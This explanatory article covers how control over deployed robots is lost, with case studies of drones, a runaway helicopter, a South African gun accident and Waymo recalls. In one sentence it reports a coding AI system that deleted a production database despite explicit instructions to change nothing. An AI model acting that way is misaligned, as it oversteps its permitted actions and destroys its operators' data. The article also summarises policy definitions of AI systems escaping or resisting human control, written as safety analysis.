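# Gradual and sudden loss of control over deployed robots: how incidents escalate and why containment can fail

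## What it means to lose control of a deployed robot

A deployed robot is a machine in real use outside the laboratory that senses, decides and moves by itself. Examples include factory arms, warehouse carts, humanoids, drones and driverless cars, which differ greatly in speed, weight and what happens when someone cuts their power. The people responsible for a robot have lost control of it when they cannot make it do what they intend, or stop it, in time to prevent harm. The loss may last less than a second, while an arm swings towards a worker and nobody can reach the stop button, or it may develop over months, as staff repeatedly reset a machine without finding out why it needs resetting.

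Once a robot begins to fail, people can end the failure with an emergency stop on the machine, a command over the network, advice from a remote assistant, a manufacturer's recall or a regulator's order. Each method takes time and depends on a person or system noticing the failure. Understanding how a robot normally works helps show where these methods can go wrong.

### The control loop and the people around it

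*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, describes a robot's operation as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings. A model selects an action, a controller turns it into commands, and motors or other actuators carry them out. New measurements then show what happened, and the loop begins again.

The checking step is easy to overlook. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot is told to wash a cup, but its gripper closes without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. All three failures look the same from outside, and a robot that assumes a closed gripper is holding the cup will continue the task without it. Delays within the loop also matter because the world keeps changing while the robot computes,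 so a target that was correct when the camera recorded it can be wrong by the time the hand arrives.

People form a slower loop around this one. The operator runs the robot from day to day and can usually stop it. A remote assistant, who gives advice or confirmation when the robot cannot determine how to proceed, knows only what comes over the data link. The manufacturer can change the software of every robot of the same type, and the regulator can order all of them out of service. These people also gather information, decide, act and check the result, but an operator may do so in seconds while a manufacturer needs weeks.

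STAMP, a method used in safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as failures of parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to systems that contain AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In their terms, a controller acts on a process through an actuator and learns about it through a sensor, and control is lost when the system leaves the limits that keep it safe. A control action can go wrong in four ways: it never comes, it comes when it should not, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For a stop command, this would mean that nobody presses the button, someone shuts down a drone in safe flight, someone presses the button after the collision, or a supervisor releases the stop while a colleague is still within reach of a robot arm. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and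 duration to cause particular trouble where a person has to control something that acts much faster than people do. They worked through only one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's chat monitoring, so the scheme is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of which failures are common.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) also traces failures to sensing, decision-making or intervention. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, where ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors and the false readings eventually led to a complete loss of control. Mud on a robot's camera causes the same kind of problem. Human control can fail at the same points. The remote assistant's video may freeze, the operator may be unsure who has the authority to stop the fleet, or the stop command may go out over a link that has already failed. Losing the connection between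 a robot and the person or server that directs it is called lost link.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

The definition of loss of control given at the start covers robots that fail to move as well as robots that fail to stop. A driverless car stopped across the exit of a fire station is out of control if nobody can move it before the engines need to leave. The definition also includes a time limit, so a robot that obeys a stop command may still have been out of control if the command came too late to help anyone.

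Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level of goal. A worker beside a runaway cart may be unable to stop it while the manufacturer can still disable it remotely. A delivery company can lose control of a robot and still be able to deliver parcels.

Several older industries use "loss of control" in much the same practical sense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path or a remote pilot's inability to command an unmanned aircraft. In the car industry it can mean a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a similar definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain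 unintended outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

AI policy often defines loss of control much more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead said "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether an extremely costly recovery would count. The 2026 edition treats such scenarios as different in kind from the unintended behavior of present systems. They would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

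Most robot incidents fall well short of this. When a robot arm strikes someone, a colleague can usually cut the power and easily regain control within minutes, even if the injury is permanent. Faults such as a worn brake or a misread camera image also don't make a robot hide from its operator or resist a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the narrow definition and divides its cases into accidental and adversarial ones. It uses the term "sub-LOC" for a condition below that threshold, in which oversight has degraded but a straightforward path to full control remains.

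Scale is the other reason. Stix and colleagues sort events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt, using economic damage as a proxy for both. An event that causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage counts only as a "Deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience. They take this threshold from a US government risk assessment and adjust it for inflation. They concede that money is an imperfect measure, and it is a poor one for robots, since a machine that kills a worker would fall in the same class as one that ruins a pallet of tiles. Thresholds like this help governments prepare for national emergencies but are of little use to a factory manager deciding how far a robot arm should stand from a walkway.

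The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the robot case, because it covers losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be irreversible. Stix and colleagues think such events arguably happen already, and cite a coding system that deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

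### The timing condition

Whether people keep control of a failing robot comes down, in large part, to a comparison of two lengths of time. Containment works only if

**detection time + decision time + command time + physical stopping time < time to harm**

The four steps on the left happen in sequence, so their times add up. Both this total and the time to harm are measured from the moment the failure begins. Detection ends when a person or a device recognises that something is wrong, and decision ends with the choice of a response. Command time is how long the order takes to reach the machine, whether by a button press or a message over a mobile network. Physical stopping time is how long the machine then takes to come to rest or reach another state in which it can do no damage.

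Suppose a fault sends a robot arm towards a worker 0.8 metres away at 1 metre per second, so that it would reach the worker in 0.8 seconds. (The figures in this example and the next are illustrative.) A colleague needs perhaps 0.4 seconds to notice, 0.3 to decide and 0.5 to reach and press the emergency stop, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to halt. The total is 1.5 seconds, and the arm hits the worker before the colleague reaches the button. A laser scanner monitoring the same space might detect the movement in 0.05 seconds and need another 0.05 to process the reading and send the stop command. With the same braking time, the arm stops within 0.4 seconds and, if it brakes evenly, travels only 0.25 metres.

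Slowing the arm down also helps, even without a scanner. At half the speed, the worker has 1.6 seconds, and the arm stops in 0.15 seconds with the same braking force. The colleague's total is now 1.35 seconds, which is just enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that a controller too slow to react has to act on predictions instead, and that predictions about a complex system may be poor. A speed limit or a fence is a practical answer to this problem because the engineer has to assume only that the arm will fail one day, without predicting accurately how.

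In the second example, which runs over weeks, a software update introduces a fault in a warehouse's carts. About twice a week, a cart misjudges its position near the loading dock and drives into the walkway. Usually nobody is there, and a worker resets the cart in a few minutes. If someone is in the way one time in twenty, the first collision will come after ten weeks on average. Suppose staff take six weeks to see a pattern in the resets, the operator and the manufacturer take three more to agree that the software is to blame, and a corrected version takes two weeks to write, test and install. The response then takes eleven weeks, and the time needed to physically stop a cart is a negligible part of that.

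Time to harm is an average in this case, so whether the condition is met is a matter of probability. About 22 faults occur in eleven weeks, and the chance that at least one involves a person is 1 − 0.95²², or roughly 68%. If staff had noticed the pattern after one week, the response would have taken six weeks and the chance would have been about 46%. If they had also barred the carts from the dock at the end of that first week, while the manufacturer looked for the cause, the chance would have been about 10%, so this crude early restriction would have reduced the risk more than a faster repair.

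These two cases show the difference between sudden and gradual loss of control. In a sudden loss, harm occurs before anyone can complete a response, as with the colleague at the emergency stop. In a gradual loss, there is time to respond at each step, but the response is missing or too weak. The warehouse staff dealt with every stray cart but not with the underlying fault, so they gradually lost control of the risk even though they controlled each machine on each occasion. Whether a loss is sudden or gradual also depends on the equipment around the robot, since a scanner allows the equipment to routinely stop an arm failure that nobody could otherwise stop.

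A robot's control system has detected a danger only once it recognises the danger, which can be well after its sensors first register an object. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues, citing the official investigation, note that the car's driving system had registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly recognise her as a pedestrian or work out where she was heading. A car at city speed can generally stop in less time than that. But those seconds passed before the system had recognised the danger, so counting from the first sensor reading would greatly overstate the time it had to respond.

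### How a failure begins and how its consequences grow

A failure can begin suddenly or gradually, and in either case its consequences can grow quickly or slowly.

| Onset | Growth of consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | A drone loses a rotor above a crowd and falls within seconds. |
| Fast | Slow | A server crash halts a fleet of driverless cars at once; traffic backs up over the next hours until ambulances cannot get through. |
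| Slow | Fast | The brake in a robot arm wears down for months, then fails to hold, and the arm drops its load in under a second. |
| Slow | Slow | The camera on a sorting robot drifts out of alignment, and each week a few more parcels go to the wrong town. |

The worn brake is the case most likely to mislead an investigator. The accident is over in an instant, but the loss of control was gradual, because anyone who measured the brake in the months before could have replaced it. Barrett and colleagues summarise a similar, larger-scale pattern in writing on AI risk as "accumulative" loss of control, in which vulnerabilities build up until a trigger sets them off. Investigators who look only at the trigger will nearly always find a sudden failure. With the halted cars, the loss of control is sudden and nobody could have prevented the stop in the moment it happened, but the operator then has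 hours to clear the roads, and whether the incident becomes serious depends on how it uses them.

### Safe state, containment and kill switch

A safe state is a condition in which a robot poses no unacceptable danger where it is. For many factory arms, this means standing still with the brakes on. Some machines are fail-passive, meaning they become harmless when their power is removed, but a drone in flight is not, and neither is a humanoid that needs its motors to stay upright. For a driverless vehicle that cannot continue its trip, the goal is a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Whether stopping is safe also depends on the location, since a stop that would be harmless in a parking bay can be deadly on a railway crossing.

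Containment covers the measures that keep a failure from spreading or doing further harm. It does not have to repair anything. Barring the carts from the loading dock would have been containment even though the fault stayed in the software. Gruetzemacher, writing about far larger emergencies, warns that lifting containment before the cause is gone brings the original danger back. The same holds for restarting a single robot after a fault nobody has explained.

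A kill switch is any single device or command meant to end a robot's operation at once. It may be an emergency stop, which a person on or near the machine uses to halt its hazardous motion, or a remote off switch, which disables one or many robots by a command sent over a network. An emergency stop cuts the power either immediately or after a controlled stop, whereas some ordinary stops leave the power on. For automatic cut-offs in AI systems, Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised mechanism default to disconnection rather than continued operation. This advice is sound for a data centre, but it holds for a robot only if disconnection leads to a safe state. A drone that cuts its motors whenever its off switch develops a fault would fall on anyone underneath.

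## Sudden failures that outrun the people in charge

When a robot fails suddenly, its motors usually still work and the fault is in the commands they receive. The controller may have become unstable, the robot may have lost its link and still be carrying out an old command, or someone may have loaded a mission with a wrong position in it. Each mechanism has a well-known case, but the strength of the evidence varies widely between them. In another case, in which a gun killed nine South African soldiers, the official inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part, although software was suspected first.

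### Controllers that become unstable

A humanoid stays upright because a balance controller measures its tilt many times a second and moves the legs to correct it. The size of the correction matters. Suppose, in a much simplified example, that each correction removes *k* times the present tilt, so that

**next tilt = (1 − k) × present tilt**

With *k* at 0.5, a tilt of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. With *k* at 2.5, the corrections overshoot, and a tilt of 1 degree becomes 1.5 degrees the other way, then 2.25 degrees back, then about 3.4. At 100 corrections a second, the tilt would pass 30 degrees on the ninth correction, less than a tenth of a second after the start. A real body cannot swing that fast, because its motors reach their maximum force first. A bystander sees its limbs jerking back and forth at full power.

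A fall can push a controller into this state. Engineers choose *k* for a robot on its feet, whose legs carry its whole weight. When the robot lies on its back, its legs carry almost nothing, so the same motor force moves them much farther and *k* is effectively larger. The measured tilt is now about 90 degrees, and because no leg movement brings the body upright, the controller keeps sending large corrections. Each time a foot hits the floor, the impact jolts the body, changes the tilt reading and triggers another correction.

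A false sensor reading can make a standing robot fall. If the tilt sensor sticks at 5 degrees forward, the controller moves the body back, reads 5 degrees forward again and moves it back farther, until the robot falls over. Engineers can guard against this by comparing several sensors. They can also have the software switch off the balance controller once the robot has tilted too far to recover, so that the joints go slack or move only against resistance. Without that cutoff, the balance controller keeps running after the robot has fallen.

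A humanoid robot may have failed in this way at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. According to NDTV (2026), it fell onto its back during a demonstration, after its remote-control connection reportedly failed, and began moving its arms and legs violently. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to power it down immediately. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) gives much the same account. Neither outlet confirms that the connection failed. Both relied on a video that circulated on 20 August and on unnamed reports, and neither names a manufacturer, an investigator or anyone who worked on the robot.

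A lost connection, if there was one, would explain only part of what the video shows. It would have prevented the engineers from sending a stop command, but something on the robot still had to be driving the limbs, possibly an unstable balance controller or a fallback program that started at the wrong moment. Some viewers concluded that the robot had no off button, but the footage isn't enough to tell. The staff may have had a button and been unable to reach it past the moving limbs, or they may have pressed it without effect. Neither outlet reports how long the thrashing lasted or what ended it.

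In the same week, also in Beijing, a humanoid training for a sprint at the World Humanoid Robot Games failed to slow at the end of the track, hit a cushioned wall, nearly broke in half and threw sparks. NDTV (2026), in a separate report also based on a video, calls this a malfunction. The person who posted the clip wrote that the robot had been running too fast to brake in time, which would not require any malfunction. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. As an illustration, a robot that can slow by 3 metres per second every second needs 6 metres to stop from 6 metres per second, and 24 metres from twice that speed. A legged robot also tips forward if it brakes too hard. The organisers had put up the padding because other robots had already overshot the track, and it worked without anyone having to notice the problem in time.

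### Lost links and watchdog timers

A robot that takes its commands over a radio or mobile network needs a rule for what to do when they stop arriving. Without one, it may continue with the last command it received. If that command was to drive forward at 2 metres per second, the robot keeps going at that speed until it hits something.

Engineers usually deal with lost messages by fitting a watchdog timer, a countdown that restarts with every incoming message. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot switches to a preset fallback. The length of the countdown is a compromise. With a half-second countdown, a cart moving at 2 metres per second travels one metre on its old command before the fallback begins. With a five-second countdown, it travels ten. A countdown of 0.15 seconds cuts the distance to 30 centimetres, but if messages arrive ten times a second, a single missing message then triggers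 the fallback. Staff who see carts stop for no apparent reason twenty times a day will soon want a longer countdown.

The timer detects only a gap in messages. If the program that computes the commands freezes while another program keeps resending the last command, messages still arrive on schedule and the timer never runs out.

A badly chosen fallback can do more damage than the lost link. A humanoid can fall if its fallback cuts the power, and a drone that hovers until the link returns may run out of battery above a crowd. A drone that flies straight home may hit a building that its outward route avoided. If the link is unsteady and every brief reconnection cancels the fallback, the robot may never complete it.

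Most lost links end harmlessly. Unmanned aircraft normally circle until the connection comes back, usually within a short time, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). A procedure for the US military's Shadow drone, published by the digital rights group EFF, sends the aircraft to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" to wait for communications to return. If they do not, the operator directs the drone to a recovery point and lands it. An operator cannot do this without a link, so the step presumably relies on a second channel.

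The US Navy's Fire Scout also had a fallback that did not run. The Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds (about 1,400 kilograms), according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing one at Patuxent River in Maryland when the operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010). The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

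Press accounts disagree about how long this lasted. Space Daily's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) gives 20 minutes, and ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. The helicopter covered 23 miles in that time, so it averaged 69 or 46 miles per hour. The Navy said it never came closer than 40 miles to the capital. At those speeds, it would have reached the city in another 35 to 52 minutes if it had kept heading there.

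That left time for several people to act. Navy controllers stayed in contact with the civil aviation authority, and the helicopter's transponder broadcast the code for lost communications, which alerted air traffic controllers. The US-Canadian air defence command was about to send up F-16 fighters. Its commander, Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, later described a choice between letting the helicopter run out of fuel, with luck over a farmer's field, and shooting it down. He said the military was "not close" to firing. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and commanded the helicopter to land at a nearby airfield.

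The Navy attributed the failure to a "software anomaly", restricted how the aircraft could operate and developed a software correction. The Register reported that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. The Navy statements quoted in the press confirm a software fault but not this sequence of events. If this account is right, the helicopter had correctly detected the lost link before the command interfered. Testers could easily miss such a fault because it appears only when a message arrives within a very short interval.

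The flight was a near miss because the operators regained control before the helicopter harmed anyone. In a similar failure over Afghanistan, operators could not regain control of a Reaper drone that had also failed to follow its safety routine, and a manned US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### A wrong mission carried out correctly

A watchdog timer does not protect against a mission with the wrong coordinates, because the messages still arrive on time. The controller does not detect the mistake either, because it compares the robot's position only with the position in the mission file. Somebody has to compare the file with the real site, for instance by checking that the corners of a launch area are where the computer has placed them.

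On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show of 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept their launch data before the show. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet and began the countdown, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones did not rise in even layers, as they should have, and when they moved to form the first picture, some of them collided and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

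The board's final report followed in September 2026 and put more weight on the position settings. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the software had the centre of the show about 5 metres from the intended place and its heading wrong by about 7 degrees. The displacement from this heading error grows with distance, reaching about 12 metres for a drone 100 metres from the pivot. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The wrong centre also gave drones the wrong flight paths, so several crossed during takeoff. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The board concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre over the actual launch site.

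The drones also had a geofence, a software boundary that marks where they may fly. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated his laptop. The buffer presumably set how far a drone could stray before the fence took effect, so the old 5-metre setting allowed drones closer to the crowd.

*Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (FOX 35 Orlando, 2026) gives figures from the final report that can be used to apply the timing condition. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly and began to descend after an impact. It reached up to 66 miles per hour, or about 30 metres per second, before it crossed the geofence, and it was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when it hit him. A drone that accelerates evenly from a hover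 to 30 metres per second covers 42 metres in 2.8 seconds. The Orlando drone's path towards the audience was longer than a straight drop, so three to five seconds is a rough estimate of the time to harm.

Suppose the pilot needed one second to pick out a falling drone among hundreds, one second to decide what to do and two to enter a command. Those four seconds would take up most or all of the descent, and the drone would still need time to stop. A drone that is out of control cannot brake, and cutting its motors does not remove the speed it already has. After the collision, almost nothing the pilot did could have stopped the drone in time. Only a greater distance between the show and the crowd could still have protected the boy, and the wrong settings had reduced that distance by 18 metres.

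The crew had more time to act if the count starts earlier. The uneven layers were already visible at liftoff, when the drone still had most of its flight ahead of it. The failure began before takeoff, when the wrong settings went into the computer, and the crew could simply have delayed the show then. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows in three years, later told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through his checklist would have made the difference.

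After drones began to fall, the pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and bringing back the drones still in the air would be more dangerous. Those drones finished the show and landed without further incident, which partly supports his decision, although he could not have known at the time that the collisions were over. FOX 35 Orlando reported that 43 drones went out of control, while the NTSB had earlier counted about 43 recovered drones and another five believed to be in the lake.

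Sky Elements agreed with the board's findings. It now requires two certified pilots at each show, signed checklists and an independent check of the show's settings. It has also locked the flight settings and enlarged the safety zones. Nearly all these changes take effect before takeoff, when a crew still has time to find a mistake.

### The gun at Lohatla

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. Early coverage, including The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) and a report by ITWeb, raised the possibility of a software glitch. But the gun was hardly operating as a robot that day. According to the defence minister, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, it had an electric mode in which a computer kept the moving barrels within set boundaries, but the crews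 had set all eight guns to manual and clamped the barrels in position.

The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, each with a crew of four. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, which technicians repaired while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. Nine people died and 15 were injured.

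Other accounts of the burst do not match. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives its length as one-eighth of a second, which would mean at least 120 shots a second from a single barrel and is very unlikely. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, described a much longer event in which the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried and failed to stop it. Lekota's statement to parliament contradicts that shell count and does not mention the officer. It also does not explain why the firing stopped, whereas The Register reported that the gun had run out of ammunition. If the official timing is correct, the burst ended before anyone could have intervened.

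In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between the hand drive's selector lever and the gearbox that turned the gun had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. An inspector might have found the weakness long before the accident, as with the worn brake in a robot arm.

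The police also ruled out software, and the investigators found no human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that the information available suggested the gun had no end-stops, which would have kept it from turning outside a set arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Young's view is compatible with the board's mechanical finding, because a broken part can explain why the gun swung and missing end-stops can explain why nothing halted it. A physical stop needs no time for detection or decision, so it is one of the few protections that could have worked in an event this short.

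Outsiders could not check either explanation against the full inquiry report. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. But she told parliament, according to her reply as given in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, that the matter was so sensitive that the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked.

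## Gradual failures that build up over time

The weak pins behind the Lohatla accident had probably been detectable for some time. Three writers have tried to explain how such weaknesses persist for months or years among competent people who would gladly have fixed them. None wrote about deployed robots, but their explanations apply to robots fairly easily.

### Three accounts of slow escalation

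In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last with little slack, so trouble in one part passes straight to the next. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the operators will have no time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

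On Perrow's account, good management cannot prevent all of these accidents, and extra safety devices may cause some of them because every device adds interactions. In 2023, for example, a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its routine for pulling over after a crash.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. All seven crew members died. Engineers had first found that hot gas was eroding these seals after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next damaged seal look less alarming. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded from NASA's records that managers had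 mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them. If she is right, this kind of failure should leave a record of proper approvals in which staff accept a slightly wider range of results each time.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from an unbearable workload, which moves the organisation towards unsafe operation. People quickly notice when they save money or effort, but they rarely notice when they reduce a safety margin. In a warehouse, the maintenance team might extend the interval between brake inspections from three months to six, while the shift manager raises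 the carts' speed by a fifth. Either change alone might be harmless, but each reduces the safety margin that the other relies on. Rasmussen thought that making the safety boundary visible to the people near it would work better than telling them to be careful.

A common objection is that these accounts fit any accident in hindsight. An investigator who looks hard enough will always find two parts that interacted, a warning that somebody tolerated or a decision to save money. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, argued in 1999 that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling clearly enough for anyone to measure them. Investigators also seldom visit sites that had no accident. In a made-up example, suppose that 90% of the sites that had an accident had tolerated warnings beforehand, but so had 80% of the sites that had none. If 1% of all sites have an accident in a given year, the risk at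 a site that tolerates warnings is only about 1.1%.

The objection is much weaker if someone uses the accounts before an accident and states what would count against them.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents that good management cannot prevent | Many such systems run for decades without one |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff accept a growing range of abnormal results, with formal approval | The limit for abnormal results stays fixed until the accident |
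| Drift towards the boundary | Safety margins shrink while cost or workload pressure lasts | Margins hold steady under that pressure |

Rasmussen's prediction is the easiest to test on robots, because inspection intervals, speeds and staffing levels are all numbers that an operator already has.

### How growth exposes a rare fault

A fleet can also run into more trouble without any drift, simply by growing. For a fault that appears at random,

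**average weeks between appearances = 1 ÷ (chance per trip × trips per week)**

A fault that occurs once in a million trips will appear about once every four years in a fleet that makes 5,000 trips a week. If the fleet grows to 500,000 trips a week, the fault will appear about every two weeks, even though the robots are no less reliable than before.

A clean record from a small trial is therefore weak evidence of safety. A fleet that makes 5,000 trips a week makes 260,000 in a year, and has about a 77% chance of completing them without this fault appearing. In the larger fleet, the fault appears about 26 times a year. That is often enough for staff to get used to it, and if the first few occurrences do no harm, they can begin to accept it as normal, as Vaughan describes.

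Growth also makes raw counts misleading in the other direction, because crashes can increase while the crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Alphabet's Waymo driverless taxis tripled in Los Angeles last year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes.

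### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove on. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way. This fits the pattern Perrow described, in which parts that each make sense alone cause a failure in combination.

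The first known case was on 22 September. That day, possibly in the same event, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA inferred that other such incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

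After the news from Atlanta, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed video from its buses' stop-arm cameras and found a series of violations by Waymo's self-driving vehicles. The district's assistant police chief told reporters that the bus drivers had not reported any of them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that these events were becoming more frequent, and they found the cause in October. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Most of that time went into detection, as with the warehouse carts. The first cars had the fix within six days of the committee's approval.

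The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo again on 20 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the updates, since installation took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about eight hours on school days, in the morning and the afternoon, and was still asking in January.

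Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove.

The violations continued. One on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car correctly stopped before any other vehicle did, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this violation, because the error was in the assistant's answer.

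School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by the middle of January. Five of those came in the eight weeks after the November letter. About three of those weeks were holidays, so the rate was roughly one violation per school week, down from 1.5. At the old rate, five school weeks would have produced 7.5 violations on average, with about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The Austin count therefore cannot show whether the fix helped, only that the problem was not over.

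Investigators added another case from 25 March, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents had happened after the fix. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the faulty software was on the road for only about two months before the fix, and the period since is much longer. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's second inquiry and the NTSB's investigation are both still open.

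### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its handling of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed, attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

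Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The affected software dates back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before the cars drove enough on freeways to reveal it.

Waymo cars began entering closed construction areas again in the autumn. On 5 November three drove into one on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November. The department pointed out that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*,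 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

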